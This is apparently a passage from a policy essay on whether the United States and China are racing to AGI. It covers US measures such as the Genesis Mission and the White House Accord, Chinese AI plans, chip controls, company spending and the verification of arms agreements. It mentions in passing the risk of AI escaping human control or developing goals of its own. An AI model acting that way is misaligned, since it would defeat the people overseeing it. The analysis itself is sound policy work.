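Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations had heard about AGI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025 that it would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. That May, Vice President J. D. Vance told another New York Times interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. But David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had proved wrong. The government's record since 2024 therefore shows how officials act when only some of them expect AGI soon, and they might act differently if they all did.

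The table covers the six main measures.

| Measure | Who pays | Who directs | Who owns the models | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Agencies for their own use of AI, companies for development | White House and security agencies | Companies | Security, with some oversight |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly companies | White House | Companies | Economic and military dominance |
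| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Federal agencies | Energy Department and White House science office | Depends on agreements with partners | Science, and security through science |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies | Companies, with outside auditors | Companies | Oversight |
| Order on the term "Super Intelligence", September 2026 | Agencies | White House | Does not apply | A change of name |
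| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Government | Director of national intelligence | Companies | American leadership in AI |

### Protecting and promoting companies

Four months after Aschenbrenner argued that Chinese spying was reason enough for a government project, Biden responded to the same threat with a national security memorandum on AI that created no such project. He told the intelligence agencies to prioritise tracking foreign attempts to steal American AI and to warn developers about what they found. He also told officials to speed up permits and power supplies for data centres, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The AI Safety Institute was to test leading models before release if the companies agreed, and the Energy Department was to check whether models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

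The memorandum acknowledges that recent advances in AI had happened mostly outside government and that companies held much of the computing power and expertise. Biden's officials did not try to change this. They wanted to protect and use what the companies built. The memorandum has a classified annex, so its public text may not be the whole policy.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a race to have the largest "AI ecosystem", meaning the chips, models and applications that others build on, rather than a race to AGI. According to the plan, the country with the largest ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could win such a race by selling more than its rivals. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman had taken the main American goal to be a general technological lead, which is close to the goal in the plan.

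The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission counts nearly a hundred federal actions in the plan. Many of them would remove regulations, make it easier to build data centres or promote American AI abroad. The plan also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. It comes closer to state direction in proposing that the Pentagon seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency.

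Jacob Helberg, one of the best-known advocates of a national AGI project, gained some influence in government, but American policy was still far from that proposal. As a member of the commission that recommended the project in 2024, he had said that China was racing towards AGI. By February 2026 he was an under secretary of state and part of the American delegation to an AI summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the delegation urged allies to adopt American AI and reject global governance of the technology.

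In June 2026 Trump signed his own memorandum on AI in national security. Like much of Biden's, it was about agencies adopting the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum stresses that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how they use AI.

### The Genesis Mission

In the order that created the Genesis Mission, Trump called for a national effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, according to the text that the Federal Register (2025) released before publication. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), begins with his declaration that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The Energy Department, which would carry out most of the work, grew out of the Manhattan Project, as did several of its laboratories.

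The order directed the department to speed up science by combining the government's scientific data with its supercomputers, training "scientific foundation models" (large models that learn from research data), and building AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reported that the department had 120 days to catalogue suitable data. Officials expected national security to benefit from better materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy. CIO Dive reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, oversees the mission and coordinates the other agencies, including the National Institutes of Health.

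Like the programme that Shulman and Armstrong feared, Genesis is meant to speed up research with AI. If its agents became good at AI research as well as chemistry, the mission could become more like an AGI project. But the government relied on companies for the most capable general models. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The order had left the ownership of any inventions to be settled with such partners.

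In July 2026 Kratsios told the House science committee that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission, which he called "the crown jewel of American AI for science". ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports that Republicans at the hearing presented the mission as a way to stay ahead of China. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, said that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority "and is spending accordingly". Democrats questioned the administration's proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation, one of the main funders of basic research. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said the administration's policies were strengthening China's position. It would be odd for a government racing to lead in science to propose those cuts, although it might simply have preferred AI to other subjects.

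### Oversight and a new name

In 2026 the administration began to ask more of AI companies. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), credited America's lead to the talent of its AI industry and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. But the order also expanded federal oversight of advanced models, mainly because of fears about AI-enabled hacking. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that he asked companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

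Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The government did not publish its framework for reviewing models, and in September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process that gave the government "priority access". Such access lets officials look for dangers, but it could also let them use the models early.

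Trump then made three announcements in six days. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning it had no legal force. Basu saw it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

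Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Under the first deadlines, which Reuters reported on 3 December, the companies were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year.

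On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers a spam filter as well as a machine that outthinks everyone. The new name therefore did not mean that the government had adopted superintelligence as a goal. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a law with a new definition. Trump had called anyone who did not use his term "the enemy", but Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

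On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rather than the secret weapons programme that its name and choice of leader suggest. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure among those it would consult. Its stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). That aim is competitive, but it does not require the government to build AI itself.

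These names could still do harm. If an analyst in Beijing read that America's intelligence chief was leading a Super Intelligence Force, ten months after the president had invoked the Manhattan Project, the analyst might reasonably suspect that the United States was racing to build superintelligence.

### Trump on danger and on China

The Associated Press reported that on 14 September, two weeks before the accord, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". At the end of the month he asked companies for safety audits but promised not to "stifle" the technology. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he did not want to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

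In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". On 4 December he told reporters why he liked the term "super intelligence", then said that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", according to Giella.

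Over those three months Trump went from dismissing the danger to admitting there was some. His position on China changed less. Karnofsky had expected the wish to beat a rival to outweigh caution, and Trump's condition on guardrails is a good example. But people who fear a race between states would expect Trump to ask Congress for money for the government to build AGI. He did not, and instead used the rivalry with China as a reason to regulate companies lightly.

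### What a second Manhattan Project would cost

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. With GDP now at roughly $32 trillion, the same share would be about $128 billion a year. (Belfield's 2022 estimate of $84 billion used a lower GDP figure.) The $5 billion committed to Genesis is about a twenty-fifth of $128 billion, even if agencies spent it all in one year.

The companies' spending is much larger. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to an October article in Fortune. The total, roughly $740 billion, is 2.3% of American GDP, nearly six times what a second Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year, and almost 150 times the commitments to Genesis.

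Only part of the $740 billion is for AGI. Amazon also builds warehouses, all four companies build abroad, and many of the new computers will run ordinary business software or today's chatbots. Even if just over a sixth of the money went towards AGI, the companies would match the Manhattan Project at its peak. A government that wanted its country to reach AGI first would have little reason to duplicate this spending. People who feared a crash programme had assumed that only a state could afford one.

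Genesis's small budget is weaker evidence of American intentions than it looks, because the Manhattan Project also began small. In the three years after Einstein's letter, the American government spent less than 1% of what the bomb eventually cost. As a share of GDP, that total cost would be about $240 billion today, and Genesis has already reached about 2% of that. Anyone who judged American intentions in 1941 by the uranium committee's budget would have badly underestimated the size of the project in 1944. Genesis's stated aims are therefore better evidence than its budget, and they do not include AGI.

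### Companies with state help, or a state working through companies

This might be a race between companies that the government is helping along. Adam Tooze takes roughly this view in his October column for Caixin, where he traces AI to the private sector. He thinks the White House compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project to create urgency and drama while also reassuring people, and that the comparison sanitises a dangerous situation. Americans remember Los Alamos as a government project that succeeded. In 2026 companies were making the most important decisions about AI, and most of them would have been building it whoever was president.

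Alternatively, the government may be conducting a race of its own through the companies. It can do this by clearing their way and keeping their rivals back, and there is a good deal of evidence that it has:

- **Permits and land.** In July 2025 Trump ordered faster permits for large data centres, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private ones. One was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium.
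- **Regulation.** In December 2025 Trump moved against state AI laws with an order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that linked leadership in AI to American "dominance across many domains". Sacks wrote in 2026 that winning the AI race meant clearing away "bureaucratic hurdles", as CGTN (2026) reported.
- **Contracts and ownership.** In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later the government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, for $8.9 billion, which is more than it has committed to Genesis.

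Energy policy fits the first reading better. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to meet their data centres' energy needs without raising other customers' bills, though the pledge was not binding, according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. In a state-led race, the government would probably pay for the power.

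Companies also did much of the work on the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar. The bomb was still a state project, because the government set the goal, paid the bills and owned the result. In 2026 the leading AI companies set their own goals, raised the money from investors and owned what they built. The Pentagon's contracts were tiny compared with the companies' own budgets.

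The two readings also differ on what the government would do when a company's profits conflict with the country's lead over China. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, and a government racing China to AGI would have refused. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 was much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there, though Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. Some officials believed such sales would keep China dependent on American technology. That reasoning makes sense in a contest for market share, but much less sense if the first country to reach AGI wins everything.

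The first reading therefore fits the evidence better. The government wanted American companies to win and used its powers to help them, but it left them to decide what to build and how fast. If its leaders came to believe that AGI would decide the balance of power, the government could quickly take more control, because it already has access to unreleased models, a stake in a chipmaker and a law for directing industry.

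## Whether China is racing to AGI

People arguing about whether China is racing to AGI often mix up three questions: whether Chinese companies want to build AGI, whether the Chinese state directs or pays them to build it, and whether the companies or the state are acting because of what Americans say about AGI. The fear of a race between states is justified only if the answer to the last two is yes, since a company can pursue AGI simply for profit.

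### What Chinese companies want

Several leading Chinese AI companies are openly trying to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a Believer in a Chinese race and a Skeptic, collects their statements. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that AGI able to do most of people's work would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up about half of the world's GDP. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying that nobody knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

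The evidence has grown since then. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) mentions a leaked transcript of a private investors' meeting in May 2026, which showed that Liang was still committed to AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

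Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the problems of alignment and security to American labs and then build on the solutions. That plan depends on the American labs solving those problems and not keeping the solutions secret.

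The word may also mean something different in China. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and other machines that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to expect a sudden intelligence explosion in software. Qian suspects that each side imagines the route that suits its existing strengths, which are factories in China and chips in the United States.

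American calls for a national AGI project did not start these efforts. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, announced in April 2023 that it would set up a research group to pursue AGI, more than a year before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. ChatGPT, released five months before High-Flyer's announcement, is a more likely cause.

### AI for the whole economy

The Chinese state's largest AI policy aims to spread the use of AI rather than to build AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, published in August 2025, call for putting AI into research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Their main targets are for AI agents and new smart devices to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting those targets would not require AI as capable as a person.

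Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that Chinese leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, but that Xi Jinping sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He said that China's leaders, unlike Americans, don't fit every new result into a story about how close AGI is. *The intelligent economy* (2026), published in November in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, illustrates AI with smart cars, factory robots and driverless mining trucks.

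VandeHei (2026) points out in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials also want AI they can monitor and steer. This has sometimes slowed Chinese companies. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, ERNIE, in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it to the public. The officials were more worried about social stability than about AI escaping its makers. Still, a government desperate to reach AGI first probably would not have held up one of its leading companies.

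Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese firms as competing mainly to make AI cheap, to get people to use it and to build it into physical products. Moonshot, for example, trains a model to run on four-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual kind but need much less memory. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate other apps, and several robotics firms are trying to make thousands of humanoid robots.

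Brookings attributes Chinese companies' approach to government policy, but also to American chip controls and a shortage of money. If that is right, their interest in efficiency does not show what they would do with as many chips as their American rivals. ChinaTalk's Believer thought they would build enormous clusters. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small data centres, many of them underused. This is a good reply, because a government set on reaching AGI could have ordered the chips to be pooled.

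### Signs of a state bid for AGI

China's top leaders first used the term AGI in spring 2023, when the Politburo, the party's leading committee, stressed the need to develop it. The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a *People's Daily* article soon explained it as AI that can do many tasks instead of one. The industry ministry then made AGI a focus of a funding round that also covered the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk, the projects were to have data centres with just 1,024 chips, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters.

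In March 2026 the government's 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030, included an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although the same Chinese phrase appeared in the 2017 plan's list of research topics.

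State funding is harder to interpret. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) to AI over five years. That is about 0.14% of China's GDP a year, a little over a third of the share of US GDP that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. The yearly amount is also far more than American agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission. But the money includes loans, bonds and insurance, and some of it is for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. The state's chip investment fund raised another $47 billion in 2024. Better chips would help a country build AGI, but they would also help it make phones, cars and missiles.

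Specialists disagree about how to interpret this. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a race between the two countries "powerful, yet misleading". But CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treats the race as confirmed and describes AGI as a goal of China's national government as well as its companies.

CSET's *China's Embodied AI* suggests that anyone looking only for giant data centres might overlook part of a Chinese effort to reach AGI. National and local governments support large centres for "embodied" AI, which learns through a body that interacts with its surroundings, and ideas about how to reach AGI are broader in China than in the West. But a country with so many factories would want better robots even if it weren't pursuing AGI. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China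 is that AI is a general technology, much like electricity.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, falls between these positions. It argues that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for AI in China that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. That seems the fairest reading of the public evidence. China's state policy on AI includes some interest in AGI, and some Chinese companies badly want to build it, but the country has no visible national AGI project.

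### The size of the American lead

Whatever their aims, Chinese companies are close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the earlier scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

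Other estimates of the gap are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can finish. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Trump told reporters in September that America was about a year ahead, according to CNBC. The measurements leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true lead could be longer. Even a three-month lead could matter a great deal if AI greatly sped up research.

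American officials attribute some of China's progress to copying. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

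The dispute is over how much distillation has narrowed the gap. One American official told Reuters in November that Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese AI development called it one factor among several. Brookings also considers it only part of the explanation, because distillation has limits and Chinese labs have published innovations that leading Americans in the field recognise as genuine.

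Copying is poor evidence of a state-led race, since a company with too few chips has strong commercial reasons to do it. It matters more for safety, because if rivals can learn from each model the leader releases, the leader will struggle to build the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work. A company that relies on copying will also find it hard to overtake the company it copies.

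Most of China's leading labs let anyone download their models. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. This openness suggests that China isn't racing to AGI, since a state trying to get there before its rival would be unlikely to let its companies give that rival their best work. But giving models away also makes sense for companies that are behind, because it wins them users and reveals little that the leaders don't already know. The policy could change if a Chinese company took the lead.

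### Whether chip controls started a race

American chip export controls are a more plausible cause of Chinese alarm than anything Americans have written about AGI. The Commerce Department issued controls in 2022 and 2023. In December 2024 it also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and added about 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. In January 2025 President Biden issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and Trump withdrew it in May. Trump also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, then allowed them again that summer.

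Critics can argue that these rules led Beijing to see itself as in a race, whether it wanted one or not. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces some of the thinking behind the rules to early work on AI risk, including Bostrom's papers on openness. It describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general concern about AI misuse became a concern about what China might do if it reached AGI first. If so, the rules arose partly from fear of a Chinese AGI project and gave China a reason to start one.

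Chinese policy changed after the controls, which seem to have sped up an existing programme to build a domestic chip industry. The state chip fund's 2024 round was about as large as its 2014 and 2019 rounds combined, and MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* reports that the government is giving data centres incentives to switch from American to Chinese chips. But China was already funding its own chip industry in 2014, long before the controls of 2022, and DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that its ambitions in high technology go back decades.

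After Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to help its own chipmakers, according to Brookings. A government that expected the first country with AGI to win everything would probably have taken every chip it could get. Chinese leaders may have been planning for a longer contest, in which depending on Nvidia would be dangerous, but they were still willing to make their AI companies wait.

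Chip controls can also discourage a race. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks it would be to catch up, and the controls make it harder. They have surely convinced Beijing that Washington wants to hold back Chinese technology, since American officials have said so. It is less clear that they convinced Beijing that there is a race to AGI, because the published reasons for the first rules did not mention one.

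### What AGI would be worth to each side

A government has more reason to respond to a rival's AGI programme if it thinks AGI would be decisive. CNAS doubts that either country would automatically dominate by building it. The winner would still have to use AGI for valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing:

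- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information people receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

AGI could weaken a country as well as strengthen it. A state that lost control of its AGI could end up worse off than if it had never built one, and a country that grew richer might become harder to govern. Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage, and told Thompson that nuclear security experts have trouble accepting the idea. By his account, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does believe that losing to China in AI would be the end.

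CNAS nevertheless advises the American government to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. The advice is cautious from an American point of view, but a Chinese planner could reasonably take it as a reason to hurry, or at least to guard Chinese laboratories more closely. This is the security dilemma that Jervis described, although CNAS is a think tank and its advice is not government policy.

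### Chinese reactions to American talk of AGI

The best evidence that American talk had started a race would be a Chinese official citing Aschenbrenner, the commission's 2024 recommendation or the Genesis Mission as a reason for a Chinese AGI programme. ChinaTalk's Believer, who was looking for every sign of a race, mentions no Chinese reaction to Aschenbrenner or the commission. Brookings, writing after Genesis began, explains Chinese policy without referring to it. AI Plus already covered scientific research three months before Trump launched Genesis, so China's main plan for AI in science was not a response to Genesis. Officials may have reacted in private, or in Chinese publications that few foreigners read.

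Some public Chinese reactions to later American announcements showed little alarm. When Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The scholar Jiang Yuhao was more scornful. He argued that a new name would not change the fact that AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Someone who believes this has little reason to fear that America is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI.

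Zhou Li's essay *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026) ("From technological change to global governance"), published that month, could easily lead a reader to mistake Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, for a state programme. The essay describes the American state as tightening its control over AI, and presents Bessent as promoting Stargate to secure America's advantage. Trump did announce Stargate at the White House, but it is a private venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank.

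ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* refers to a "misperception spiral" in technology policy between the United States and China. According to Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), analysts in Beijing often look for a coordinated plot against China and miss how much Americans disagree among themselves.

The clearest case of Americans provoking a Chinese rival involves companies. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. In September the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that Anthropic gaining control of AGI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek. He also wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would go on without him. Zhang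 reports that Chinese engineers online overwhelmingly supported him. Liu's reasoning is much the same as that of the refugee physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, but he was writing about companies and did not ask for a state programme.

The Chinese army does talk about a race. In November 2026 its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, compared preparing for AI warfare to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, and warned that anyone slightly late would find it hard to catch up. But the commentary is about drones, data links and commanders who cling to old habits, and does not mention AGI.

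Chinese officials have heard about the dangers as well. In September 2026 China dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering", and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that put the threat to social stability first. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Chen did not mention human extinction. Two months later, when the two governments were already discussing AI, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

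### What outsiders cannot see

Foreign analysts have to work from official documents, company statements, interviews and leaks. They cannot see classified military research or unreleased models, and they don't know what Xi privately believes about AGI. *Guangming Daily* quoted him asking at the 2026 World AI Conference how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. The question shows that he has considered the subject, but it doesn't show whether he wants China to build AGI first.

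China's public restraint may also be aimed at foreign audiences. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", which ChinaTalk's Believer dismissed as an attempt not to frighten the Americans. Policy could change quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that since 2017 Beijing had swung between controlling AI and promoting growth, depending on how confident it was in Chinese technology and how well the economy was doing. After DeepSeek's success, confidence was high but the economy was weak, which made Beijing's next moves unusually hard to predict.

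ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors to concentrate their resources and change how they talk about AGI at the same time. Xi has praised "two bombs, one satellite", the state campaign that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, but by early 2025 he had not applied the idea to AGI. Foreigners could see only part of that campaign. In 1964, American satellite photographs of the test site let Washington predict China's first atomic explosion, but analysts wrongly expected the bomb to use plutonium rather than uranium.

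## Whether knowledge of the danger has led rivals to negotiate

Neither the United States nor China can easily see what the other's AI researchers are doing. That uncertainty can push states to race, but it can also give them a reason to bargain, a response that people who feared a race mostly left out. An AI that escaped human control would harm every country, including the one that built it, so every government could gain from a limit on AI development. But each side needs some way to check on the other, because a state that kept to the limit while its rival cheated would lose the race and still face the risk of an accident.

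Katzke and Futerman's example, in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, can show how good the checks have to be. Suppose a country that races alone expects 12, so cheating is tempting. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other country to start racing too, which leaves the cheat with 1 instead of 12. Cheating is then worth 12(1 − q) + q on average, and it stops paying when

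12 − 11q < 10, which simplifies to q > 2/11.

Inspectors who caught one cheat in five would be enough to deter cheating, provided they caught it early. The numbers are invented, but early detection matters whatever the numbers are. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, inspectors who took a year to find a secret project would not deter anyone.

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and each relied on its own satellites to check that the other complied. A missile silo is large, immobile and has no peaceful use, so a country can let its rival count its silos without giving away much else.

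In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical in function and it is used throughout both the army and the economy. Large data centres are visible in satellite images, which is why Katzke and Futerman were hopeful about inspections, but the images cannot show whether the chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could find out only by examining some of the most valuable secrets a company or army has, and they might take what they learned home with them.

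Vaynman and Volpe would therefore give up on controlling AI itself and try to make military AI recognisable. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as separate hardware for military systems or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved products and shut other firms out of their markets. This could help with autonomous weapons but would do less about AGI, because a civilian system that escaped control could be just as dangerous as a military one.

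Karl Mueller, in the same collection, considers how to keep a state from attacking a rival's AGI project. The rival can protect or hide the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the other state by being more open or sharing technology. Threats work poorly against sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Hiding a project makes it harder to reassure other states about it, so a government that guards against attack this way may make an agreement less likely.

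American diplomats have a particular reason to worry about cheating. In 2015 President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies. Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET, told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that people generally agreed the theft had resumed within months. She said many of the people who work on AI diplomacy had worked on cybersecurity and remembered this.

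### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on chip policy at CSET, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans discussed safety and complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides announced no agreement, and neither mentioned AGI in its public account. They held no second round while Biden was in office.

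Toner thought the meeting "didn't go terribly, but it also didn't go great". She said the Americans sent some of their best people on AI policy, while the Chinese sent diplomats who specialised in the United States and knew almost nothing about AI. This suggested to her that the Chinese government did not see the subject as a priority.

The wider relationship was also bad. Toner told Wiblin that the two governments were "barely talking at all" and that China had suspended talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The United States usually wanted talks more than China did, so China could refuse them to show its anger or get something in return. In July 2024 China broke off separate talks on nuclear arms over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

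Even with better relations, the two governments would have had trouble negotiating over AGI. Toner saw very little agreement between them about what AGI was, whether anyone could build it soon, or whether it would be dangerous. Officials will not give up much to avoid a danger they don't believe in. This supports Tomasik's view that governments are more likely to cooperate if they learn about AGI early, and it is a reason not to keep them uninformed.

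In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise addressed loss of control in one narrow setting, not AGI. It was easy to make, since neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The leaders set up no way to verify compliance. Trump took office two months later, and his administration did not hold an official dialogue on AI with China until September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

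### China's proposals of 2025

In July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that China wanted to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. His government also published a plan for global AI governance. It called for risk assessments and shared safety standards, but much of it was about helping poorer countries get AI, and it proposed no limit on building AGI.

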